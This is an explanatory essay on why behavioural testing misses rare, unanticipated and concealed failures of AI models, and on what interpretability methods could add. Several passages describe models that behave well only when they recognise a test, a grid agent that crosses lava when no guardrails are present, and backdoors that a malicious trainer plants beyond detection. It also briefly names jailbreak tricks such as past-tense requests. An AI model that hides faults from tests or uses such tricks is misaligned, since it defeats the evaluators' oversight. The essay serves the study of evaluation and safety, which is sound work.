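# Why behavioural tests miss new failures of AI models, and what knowledge of internal mechanisms would add

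## What a behavioural test records, and what a mechanism is

In a behavioural test, people give an artificial intelligence (AI) model some inputs and mark its outputs. They learn nothing directly about the computation in between. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the workings of neural networks, calls behavioural testing the default way of assessing such systems. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead study a model's internal computation and try to establish how it produces the outputs. People disagree about whether this work can do much about the failures that tests miss.

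The dispute exists because nobody writes the rules of a modern AI model by hand. When an ordinary program misbehaves, an engineer can read the code to find out why. The developers of a neural network choose the data and the training procedure, and training then sets many numbers (billions, in a large model) whose combined effect nobody planned in detail. A model can therefore surprise its developers as much as its users.

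### Three kinds of test, one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. For each item, testers record the input, the output and a mark. If a model gets 920 of 1,000 questions right, its accuracy is 92%.

In red-teaming, people, or other AI models working for them, try to provoke a bad output, for instance by presenting a request for weapon-making instructions as a scene in a novel. They record their attempts and which ones worked. Because red-teamers are deliberately trying to cause bad outputs, a success rate of 30 in 1,000 attempts is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user will get them.

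In a user trial, people use the model for the kind of task it is meant for, and testers record the users' requests, the model's responses and often what the users did with them. This comes closest to real use, but only for the people and tasks in the trial.

All three yield the same sort of evidence. Let X be the set of all inputs a model could receive, and D the finite set of inputs that the testers tried. The testers have a list that pairs each input in D with the output that followed. Anything they believe about how the model behaves on the rest of X is an inference.

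Testers turn the list into a score by dividing the number of failures by the number of opportunities for failure. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) makes this point about reports of AI harms, where the number of failures means very little without the number of opportunities. Regulators can compute crashes per million miles for self-driving cars because the miles are counted, but there is no such count of the occasions on which a deepfake could have done harm. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, or use may have doubled.

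Benchmark testers know exactly how many questions they asked, but they also chose those questions. A score of 92% on 1,000 questions measures performance on those questions, and it applies to daily use only to the extent that daily use resembles them.

An aggregate statistic, which summarises many results in one number, also leaves out most of the information in the list. The score would be 92% whether the 80 wrong answers were scattered slips or all concerned drug doses for children. Barez and colleagues add some less obvious problems. Test questions leak into training data, and even one copy there can inflate a score. Benchmark scores reach their ceiling well before the ability that people care about does, and then no longer separate good models from better ones. Some tasks have faulty marking. If a developer keeps updating a model after release, the score describes a version that is no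 longer running.

### What makes a failure novel

A novel failure is one that did not appear in testing. This can happen for three different reasons, each of which a driving test can illustrate.

Take a driver who forgets to check the mirror at one junction in two thousand. The examiner watches thirty junctions and will very probably see nothing wrong. This is a rare failure: the inputs are of the kind tested, but the fault is too infrequent to turn up in the sample. (How small a failure rate a clean record can rule out is a question of statistics, and it has a fairly exact answer.)

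Another driver passes the test in July, then skids in January when driving on ice for the first time. This is an unanticipated failure on a kind of input that the test did not cover. Researchers call inputs in-distribution if they come from the same source as the test or training data, and out-of-distribution if they differ from that data in kind. A test can also miss a failure because of what the examiner marks. An examiner who scores only steering and signalling will not record that the driver shouts at cyclists, even if it happens during the test.

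The last driver keeps to the limit while the examiner is in the passenger seat and speeds when alone. This is a concealed failure, which a test misses because behaviour is different during the test. In an AI model, it may depend on test recognition, the ability to tell a test from real use. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that benchmarks fail to capture how models "perform for the test". A failure counts as concealed, with or without a motive, if something in the computation differs between test inputs and other inputs and the output differs with it.

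Rare, unanticipated and concealed failures need different remedies. More testing of the same kind will eventually turn up a rare failure, but more test drives in July won't show how a car handles ice. A tester who thinks of ice can add it, and a skid on ice then becomes an ordinary test result. Whether a failure is unanticipated therefore depends on the test, and the same failure can be unanticipated for one developer and routine for another. The line between rare and unanticipated failures is also blurry. A misspelt drug name could be an uncommon case of a familiar kind of question or a new kind, depending on how finely one sorts questions. Concealed failures are harder to deal with, because neither a larger sample nor a more imaginative tester helps as long as the model's computation still separates the new test from real use.

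### Inside the model

A network's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they change with each input. People with black-box access see only the inputs and outputs, while white-box access also lets them inspect and alter the weights and activations.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the network keeps a long list of activations and revises it layer by layer, by addition:

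new activations = old activations + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings information to a token from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part then transforms the information at that token. Each part adds its output to a running total, so researchers can study how much a given part contributed.

Single activations are hard to interpret because one activation is often high for several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many activations that stand for something, such as a concept. In the simplest picture, a feature is a direction in the space of activations, and projecting the activations onto that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues treat this picture as a useful approximation with known exceptions. They also require that changing the feature change the behaviour associated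 with the concept, which is a stricter condition than many people set.

A mechanism is the computation inside a model that produces a given behaviour. Researchers often describe a mechanism by drawing a circuit, a diagram of the parts of the network involved, with arrows showing how information flows between them.

A model's mechanism can differ greatly from what its outputs suggest. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that researchers trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and carry. The network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, and the researchers understood this only in retrospect. Correct answers would have been the same under either method, so they could not have shown which one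 the network used.

### Reading activations and changing them

Suppose a medical chatbot sometimes recommends adult doses for children. We would want to know whether the model loses the information that the patient is a child, or keeps it but doesn't use it to choose the dose.

A researcher could start with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations. She collects activations from many conversations, labels each "child" or "adult", and trains the probe to predict the label. The usual form is ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers she fits to the labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction ŷ. If the probe does well on new conversations, the activations contain information about the label.

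Even if a probe can detect a property from a model's activations, the model may not use that information. It may be left over from earlier layers and unused by later ones. The probe may also be detecting something that correlates with the property, such as the word "paediatrician". A complicated probe may even produce the answer through its own computation. To check for this last possibility, researchers can train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. A large difference suggests that the result comes from the activations rather than the probe's flexibility. This check does not test whether the model uses what the probe finds.

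For that, the researcher needs an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations or weights, made to see whether the output changes. She can delete the information. If w is the direction that the probe found, she replaces h with

h − (h·w / w·w) w

which removes whatever part of h lies along w, and lets the model carry on from there. Or she can transplant it, by taking that part of the activations from a conversation about a child and inserting it into one about an adult. If the dose falls, the model was using the information.

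Interventions give stronger evidence than probes because a probe can pick up a correlation that isn't causal. Wet pavements, for example, are an excellent sign that people have their umbrellas up, but hosing down a pavement doesn't make anyone open an umbrella. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to suggest which parts of a network might matter, and interventions to find out whether they do.

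Interventions can also mislead. A deletion may change nothing because the model holds a second copy of the information elsewhere, or change a great deal because it damaged something besides its target. Barez and colleagues also warn that a researcher can shift a model's behaviour in the desired direction through a process that has little to do with how the behaviour normally arises. A successful intervention shows that the altered part of the model can influence the behaviour, but this falls well short of a full account of the mechanism.

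### Prediction and explanation

Predicting failures and explaining them are different tasks, though easily confused, and either can be done without the other. The number of crashes per million miles may give a decent forecast of next year's total without explaining any of the crashes. An investigator who finds a cracked bolt in the wreckage has explained one crash, but can't predict which car will crash next until someone inspects the bolts in other cars.

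The same goes for AI models. Barez and colleagues imagine testers who discover that a request for bomb-making instructions gets past the safeguards when it comes with a threat to delete the model. They can predict that the trick will work again, but they do not know why the safeguards failed or which part of the model was responsible.

White-box methods do not automatically do better. A probe that reads a model's activations might predict errors very well without revealing their cause. Circuits can have the opposite weakness. Miller and colleagues (2024), cited by Sharkey and colleagues, found that a circuit may approximate a model's average behaviour on a task well but its behaviour on individual inputs badly. Such a circuit summarises the model's behaviour, and may not help someone trying to explain one bad output.

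Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. This demanding standard is useful because a plausible story about a past failure does not meet it. They also concede that predicting behaviour in advance is harder than monitoring it as it happens.

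### Three claims and a standard

People who want AI developers to look inside their models tend to rely on three claims: that behavioural tests cannot predict failures nobody thought to test for, that summary scores cannot explain an individual failure, and that knowledge of a model's internal mechanisms would help with both.

The claim about prediction needs to be split, because a test may predict rare failures tolerably well but be hopeless at predicting concealed ones. The claim about explanation is close to true by definition, because a percentage contains no information about any one case. But it is narrower than it sounds, because a tester can learn something about the cause of an error from outputs alone, by rewording the failed question one phrase at a time and seeing when the error goes away.

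The claim about mechanisms still needs evidence. A fair test must compare a forecast based on knowledge of mechanisms, made before the forecaster has seen the failure, with the best forecast available from outputs alone.

Researchers have to make the forecast before the failure, because they can extract millions of features from a large model and some will look suspicious after any failure. They also have to compare it with a forecast based on outputs alone, which may already be good enough. Barez and colleagues report that a plain written instruction often steers a model's behaviour better than methods that change its activations, and something similar could hold for forecasting. Researchers often score forecasts by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case (here, a failure) above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If outputs alone gave an AUC of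 0.80 and internal evidence raised it to 0.81, the internal evidence would have added almost nothing, even if 0.81 looked good by itself.

The equivalent requirement for an explanation is an intervention. Changing the supposed cause should make the failure go away, preferably in similar cases too. Even then, it can be hard to know whether the explanation is right, so some researchers work with planted failures. They deliberately train a fault into a model so that they already know the cause when others look for it.

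Barez and colleagues think mechanistic analysis is needed to detect aims that do not show in a model's outputs, explain how a behaviour comes about, provide guarantees that hold beyond the inputs tested, and prove that a model lacks some ability. The last use is perhaps the most persuasive in principle. A test can prove that a model can write malware by getting it to produce one working example, but even a thousand refusals would not prove that it can't. The case is weaker in practice, because much of this research studies a simplified stand-in for the model, and Barez and colleagues accept that failing to find a mechanism for deception in the stand-in does not establish that the model has none. Building one type of stand-in for a model with nine billion weights can also take thousands of hours of processor time.

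Many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, an assumption that Barez and colleagues call "largely untested". Sharkey and colleagues had observed in 2025 that interpretability research had produced few tools that anyone used to make leading systems safer. Barez and colleagues report no agreement on whether better training will one day make mechanistic analysis unnecessary. They expect it to stay indispensable in the near term, because it lets researchers diagnose failures that behavioural evaluation will miss. They may well be right, but their expectation also depends on the assumption that understanding mechanisms makes models safer.

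## Mathematical arguments: what a clean test record can establish

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 test questions through a medical chatbot and finds no dangerous advice. The failure rate may still be above zero, since a model that fails once in 10,000 answers will usually answer all 3,000 safely. After n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

### The rule of three

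Let p be the chance that the model fails on a random input. It passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a clean record would be an unlikely fluke. By convention, the tester rules out every value of p at which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The largest value she can't rule out satisfies

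(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

With 3,000 clean tests the bound is 0.1%, so the developer can't rule out as many as 1,000 failures in a million uses. To certify that the chatbot fails no more than once in ten million uses, she would need about 30 million clean tests. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% raises the bound from 3/n to 4.6/n. A single failure among the n tests raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n. If she then repairs the fault, the model changes slightly, and the repair may introduce a new fault.

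The 95% means that if the failure rate were above 0.1%, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the rate is below 0.1%, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before she started.

This is a practical problem for language models because so many people use them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would produce a million failures daily, and a rate of one in ten million would still produce a hundred. Jones and colleagues try to extrapolate beyond the sample, which requires more information than pass/fail results.

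### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Reliability engineers worked through this problem decades ago. A commonly quoted requirement for critical systems in civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this requirement leaves about a 10% chance that a given system will fail catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many critical systems.

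The same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test such a system by running it until it failed. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the average wait for one failure would be about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years.

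Engineers had hoped to get round the problem by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after one repair to less than 0.08% after six. If the fitted trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Common bugs tend to show up first, so the remaining ones are rarer and each repair reduces the failure rate by less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Developers who patch a language model after each successful red-teaming attack probably face similar diminishing returns.

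*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the argument to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no more deadly, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, by the rule of three again (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. This is the best case, because it assumes the cars kill nobody. If the cars sometimes killed people but were 20% safer than human drivers, the company would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of showing the improvement.

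Common failures take far fewer miles to test for. Human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that the same fleet could show that it matches that rate with 1.6 million crash-free miles, driven in about a month. A company could therefore learn quite quickly whether its cars crash too often, but it would need much longer to learn whether they cause too many deaths.

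Some regulators responded by limiting how reliable engineers could assume software to be. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a system had to be more reliable than that, engineers had to add separate safety mechanisms. This remains an option for AI, at least where a second safeguard exists.

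### Inputs that nobody tested

The rule of three assumes that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs in real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, so two users may find the same program very different in reliability. The problem is worse for testers of a general-purpose chatbot, because they can't list the environments in which it will be used.

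To see how much this matters, split real use into two parts. A share 1 − w resembles the test inputs, and the remaining share w lies in a region that nobody tested. The overall failure rate is then

(1 − w) × (failure rate in the tested region) + w × (failure rate in the untested region)

After n clean tests, the tester can bound the failure rate in the tested region at 3/n. She has no bound for the untested region, where even a model with a perfect record might fail every time. If she assumes the worst, the failure rate there is 1, and her overall bound becomes

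(1 − w) × 3/n + w

Suppose only one use in a thousand falls in the untested region, so w = 0.1%.

| Clean tests | Bound if w = 0 | Bound if w = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 0.10001% |

With 3,000 tests, the untested region only doubles the bound. With 30 million, it accounts for almost all of the bound, and more tests of the same kind cannot bring the bound below 0.1%. The developer would do better to spend her money finding out what her tests leave out.

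The floor is as high as 0.1% because the argument assumes that the model always fails in the untested region. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar step in the design of fault-tolerant systems, where an engineer estimates the chance that an assumption holds and, to be safe, supposes that the system always fails when the assumption is false. This is usually far too pessimistic for language models, which often handle unfamiliar inputs well. If the tester had reason to think that the model fails on at most 10% of inputs in the untested region, the floor would fall to 0.01%. But clean results from the tested region don't give her that reason, because two models with the same test record can behave quite differently in the untested region.

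She also has to know w, and knowing it for a failure she hasn't anticipated is close to a contradiction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that testing before release cannot anticipate all future failure modes. It gives the example of harmful requests that get past a model's safety training when someone puts them in the past tense. Before anyone had tried this, a tester had little reason to treat past-tense requests as a separate region, let alone estimate how many users would make them. Learning about this trick doesn't help her estimate w for the next one.

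Nor is w the same for everyone. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint, gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers test on data with hardly any snow and then sell to someone who lives in a snowy region. He derives a minimum error for anyone who estimates the failure rate in use from test outputs alone:

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

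Here ε is the share of test inputs with snow, δ is the share of real trips with snow, L is the difference that snow makes to the failure rate, and m is the number of tests. Suppose snow appears in one test in 10,000, the engineers run 1,000 tests, and half the owner's trips are in snow. One car never fails, and another always fails in snow but never otherwise (so L = 1). The formula gives 0.5/4 × 0.905, or about 11 percentage points of error, averaged over the two cars. This is because there is a 90% chance that the tests contain no snow. The two cars then have identical records, so the engineers must give them the same estimate, even though their true failure rates for this owner are 0% and 50%.

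Leaked test questions create a similar problem, because if the model has memorised the answers, testers may learn only how it handles those questions. Talwar (2026) proves in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* that when test data may have been part of a model's training, testers can evaluate the model accurately from its outputs only if the distribution of inputs is close to having small support. This means roughly that a limited number of distinct inputs make up nearly all of the use. A chatbot that answers the same 50 questions about opening hours might meet this condition, but a general-purpose assistant almost certainly wouldn't.

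### A fault that hides from the test

Even perfectly representative questions may not reveal a concealed failure. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a clean record should reassure a suspicious tester.

Let s be the probability that she gives, before testing, to the model having a serious fault. Let c be the chance that a faulty model would pass all her tests. A sound model passes them for certain. After a clean record, her suspicion should be

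sc / (sc + 1 − s)

If a faulty model would show its fault in one test in 1,000, its chance of passing 1,000 tests is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. A tester who initially put the chance of a fault at 5% would lower it to about 1.9% after 1,000 clean tests, and to below 0.3% after 3,000. But if a faulty model would never show its fault under test, it would be certain to pass, so her estimate would stay at 5% even after a million clean tests.

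She usually won't know whether a fault would show up in tests. Suppose her 5% suspicion is split equally between a fault that would show in one test in 1,000 and a fault that would never show. After 1,000 clean tests, her suspicion is about 3.5%. More clean tests can lower it only to about 2.6%, because they can't rule out the fault that never shows.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates such a fault with an artificial agent crossing a grid that contains lava. The agent takes the safe route during evaluation, when there are guardrails, but takes a shortcut through the lava when there are none. Someone who always tests with guardrails will see no failures, however many grids she tries. According to the preprint, passing a more sophisticated set of tests is evidence of good behaviour under similar conditions, but doesn't logically rule out different behaviour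 elsewhere. A tester who suspects that the guardrails matter can remove them from the grid, but she may not know what plays the same role for a language model.

However, a model must recognise tests very reliably to pass a large number of them by concealment. If a model misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise a test, and it recognises 99.9% of tests, it will misbehave in about one in 1,000, and her suspicion after 1,000 clean results is again 1.9%. If it recognises only 99%, its chance of passing all 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000, and her suspicion after a clean record falls almost to zero. These figures assume that the model's mistakes are independent. A model that relies on one dependable cue, present in every test, would make no mistakes.

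The other weak point is the initial 5%, which cannot come from the tests. Littlewood and Strigini found that any claim of very high reliability depends mostly on such prior beliefs. An observer who starts with almost no opinion and sees a program run for some period without failing should give only even odds that it will run for the same period again. An observer who expects a median of a million further hours without failure after 1,000 hours of failure-free testing must have more or less believed in that level of reliability before the tests. That earlier belief needs its own evidence, such as how the developer built the system or how similar systems have behaved.

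Cryptography provides stronger results for deliberate sabotage. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can plant some faults that no feasible amount of testing will find, and that in certain simple kinds of model such a fault can also go undetected in a full inspection of the weights. Inspecting a model's internals therefore isn't guaranteed to reveal every fault either, although the proofs give no reason to think that ordinary training produces faults of this sort.

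### What the bounds assume

All these arguments are about guarantees, and many decisions about AI don't need one. The bound of 0.1% after 3,000 clean tests is the highest failure rate the tester can't rule out, and the real rate may be far lower. Someone choosing between two models to summarise meetings wants to know which usually does better, and a few hundred examples may well be enough to tell. The bounds matter when a single failure would be very damaging, or when a model has so many users that even a tiny failure rate causes a lot of harm.

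The rule of three also requires independent tests, and benchmark questions are often similar to one another. If a tester makes 3,000 questions by rewording 300 originals ten times each, and the model always passes or fails all ten versions together, she has only 300 independent tests. Her upper bound on the failure rate is then 1%, rather than 0.1%.

She must also assume that neither the model nor its use will change. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) agrees that this assumption is normally wrong, but he defends Kalra and Paddock against a critic who thought they had picked numbers to suit their conclusion. He thinks it is useful to ask what a test record would prove if nothing changed, because a claim that fails under such favourable conditions was overoptimistic from the start.

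The most important assumption for the dispute about mechanisms is that the tester knows only which tests the system passed and failed. Engineers usually know more than that. If a bridge holds a 40-tonne lorry, they don't need to test it with a 30-tonne one, because they understand how load affects steel. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testers can't make the same kind of inference about ordinary software, because its failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events and there may be no equivalent of load.

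Knowledge of a mechanism might provide one. Suppose two programs have each added 100 pairs of numbers correctly. If a programmer knows that one of them carries digits, as children learn to do at school, and treats every column alike, its record is good evidence that it will add billions of other pairs correctly. The same record would be evidence about only those 100 sums if she knew that the other program looks up its answers in a table. Similarly, a researcher who showed that a chatbot uses one computation for all drug doses could extend her results to drugs she had not tested, which would lower the failure rate she has to assume in the untested region. If she found the part of the model that distinguishes tests from real use, she could stop treating the 5% as a guess.

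Claims about structure can also be wrong and give false confidence. Butler and Finelli describe a scheme in which three teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But they cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli argue that establishing independence at the level required would take as much testing as the scheme was supposed to save. A researcher who has traced the dose computation for ten drugs and assumes that the other thousand work the same way is taking a similar risk.

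Srivastava does put a number on what white-box access could contribute. Suppose a tester has a probe that detects whether the model is in its dangerous state. He defines the probe's quality γ as the sum of its accuracy on dangerous inputs and its accuracy on ordinary ones, minus 1, so that a perfect probe scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0. To estimate the failure rate in use to within e, with a probability of at most h of missing that target, it is enough to examine

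(18 / (γ²e²)) × ln(12/h)

inputs. A probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input has γ = 0.8. With e set at 5 percentage points and h at 5%, about 62,000 inputs would do. This is a large but manageable number, whereas the tester with only outputs faced an error that she could not remove without finding the trigger.

The comparison overstates the probe's advantage, though. The calculation assumes that the probe's quality is known, which it would not be for a kind of failure that nobody has yet seen. Srivastava also allows the white-box tester to use inputs from real use, but not the black-box tester. With those inputs, the black-box tester could also test the model under real conditions, without examining its internals.

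## Controlled comparisons: models with equal scores that fail differently

Two medical chatbots each answer 10,000 test questions and get 200 wrong, so both score 98%. The test includes 200 questions about children. Chatbot A gets 4 of these wrong, and chatbot B gets 80 wrong.

| | Errors on 200 questions about children | Errors on 9,800 other questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 4 (2%) | 196 (2%) | 98% |
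| Chatbot B | 80 (40%) | 120 (1.2%) | 98% |

A hospital for adults should choose B, which makes fewer mistakes about adults, but a children's hospital should avoid it. If half of all questions were about children, A's error rate would still be 2%, but B's would rise to about 21%.

A tester can find the problem by separately counting the errors on questions about children, provided someone recorded which questions those were. Recounting would not help if the test contained no such questions.

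Close scores are common among leading models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes a study which found that the top models' scores had bunched together on 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. It also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers often can't tell whether a small lead is real, let alone whether two models make the same mistakes.

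### Identical training, different failures

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. Developers who select models only by their scores on such data can't choose between them, even if some would do much worse in real use.

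A simple model of an epidemic shows how this can happen. Let β be the number of people each patient infects per day at the start, and D the number of days a patient stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at a rate of

β − 1/D

per day. If β is 1.3 and D is 1, the rate is 0.3. If β is 0.4 and D is 10, the rate is also 0.3. Early case counts therefore can't distinguish a one-day disease from a ten-day disease. But under the standard equations, about 3% of the population would be infectious at the peak of the one-day disease, and about 40% at the peak of the ten-day disease. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data and found equally good fits whose predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart. The fit they got depended on the value of D at which the program began its search.

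Neural networks also start from arbitrary values. A number called the random seed determines these initial weights and the other random choices in training. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network many times, changing only the seed, and checked that the copies scored about the same on the standard test. They then gave the copies stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour.

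In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on pixelated ones. The spread depended on how the photographs were altered, and when only brightness was changed, the standard deviation was just 0.3 points.

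The copies also made different mistakes on the standard test. On average, two copies gave different answers for 16% of the ImageNet photographs, despite their nearly identical scores. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows objects in more varied settings, they disagreed on 51%. Copies of a larger classifier trained on far more images disagreed less often, on 6% of the ImageNet photographs and 25% of those in ObjectNet.

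D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They trained BERT, an early transformer, five times from scratch, then trained each version further on specific tasks with 20 different seeds, making 100 models per task. One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the standard test. The stress test used sentences in which "he" or "she" might refer to someone with a stated job, and the wording determined the answer. Some models still relied on gender much more than others. The correlation between a model's choices and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and the models' standard scores barely predicted it.

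### Shortcuts and hidden subgroups

A model that uses gender to interpret a pronoun has learned a shortcut, a pattern that often gives the right answer but isn't what the developers wanted it to learn. D'Amour and colleagues build on Geirhos and colleagues (2020), who called this shortcut learning, and McCoy and colleagues (2019), who built a test for shortcuts in language. In that test, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, it often does when the two sentences share many words. A model that relies on shared words will therefore conclude that "the postman chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the postman".

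D'Amour and colleagues' 100 BERT models for this task all scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one standard test. Their scores varied much more on stress tests, including McCoy's, and the standard score barely predicted how well a model did on McCoy's test.

Other shortcuts arise because a model needs them to get the best possible score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions, which predicted cancer in the training images. Every copy would tend to have such a fault, so comparing copies would not reveal it. But if copies with equal scores differ, the training data did not force the fault on them. The developer may be able to choose a better copy without lowering the score on the standard test, but she needs a stress test to identify it.

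Medical images can also contain subgroups that nobody has labelled, a problem Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied in 2020. A tester can compare error rates for different skin types only if someone has recorded each patient's skin type. D'Amour and colleagues had those records when they tested ten copies of a skin-condition classifier. Accuracy varied more between copies on some skin types than overall, although chance could explain most of the extra variation. They also tested ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease. Performance varied more between these copies on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test, and chance was an unlikely explanation.

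These models are small and old by current standards, and it is less clear how much the seed matters in today's large language models. Repeating the experiment properly would mean training the same large model many times, which would be extremely expensive. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) studied how seeds affect fine-tuning, the cheaper stage in which developers adapt an existing language model. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that evaluation results vary a great deal, but it also cites research suggesting that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If so, two leading models with equal scores may differ less than two copies of BERT did, and they may share faults that comparing them would not expose.

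### Errors that come and go

A single model can also fail differently from one run to the next. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities, so the model may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time.

Hägele and colleagues used this variation to separate consistent errors from inconsistent ones. For example, two models could each average 60% on ten questions. One always gets the same four wrong, while the other has a 60% chance of getting each question right on each attempt.

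To separate the two kinds of error, mark a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, and let p be the share of runs in which the model gets a question right. Its average error on that question is

(1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (1 − p)² is the squared bias, which measures how far the average answer is from the correct one. The term p(1 − p) is the variance, which measures how much the answers differ from one another. For the erratic model, p is 0.6 on every question, so the error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, and variance accounts for 60% of it. The steady model also has an average error of 0.40, but none of it is variance, because p is always 0 or 1. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They calculate it this way for coding tasks, marking each automated check the code has to pass, and use a similar calculation based on probabilities for multiple-choice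 questions.

Hägele and colleagues tested several language models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Questions that need long reasoning tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate on average as the short ones, but their errors were less consistent.

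In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. As the models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the errors became less consistent, although this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

Inconsistent errors make a single failure harder to explain. Suppose a chatbot recommends an adult dose for a child, and an investigator asks the same question again. The chatbot may now get it right, although nobody has fixed anything. If the developer saved the conversation, she can run the same tokens through the same weights and study the activations. She might learn why the model had, say, a 30% chance of giving the adult dose. But no mechanism in the model will explain why it gave that dose in this particular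 run, because the software made a random choice.

She also needs more evidence to show that an intervention worked. If she changes the supposed cause and the chatbot then gives the right dose once, this proves little, because the unaltered model would have given it 70% of the time. As with clean test records, she would need a run of successes to make luck an unlikely explanation. Nine in a row would be enough here, but she would need about 300 if the original failure rate were 1%.

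Reducing a model's errors may not require explaining them. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's attempts at each science question. The variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging is useful for a model that answers questions, but much less useful for one that acts on its answers, because it can't undo actions such as deleting a file.

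In an opinion piece, *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) objects that the study measures consistency against a benchmark's correct answers rather than against reality. She is particularly worried about "epistemic drift", in which a model's answers move steadily away from the truth but stay consistent and still pass the usual checks.

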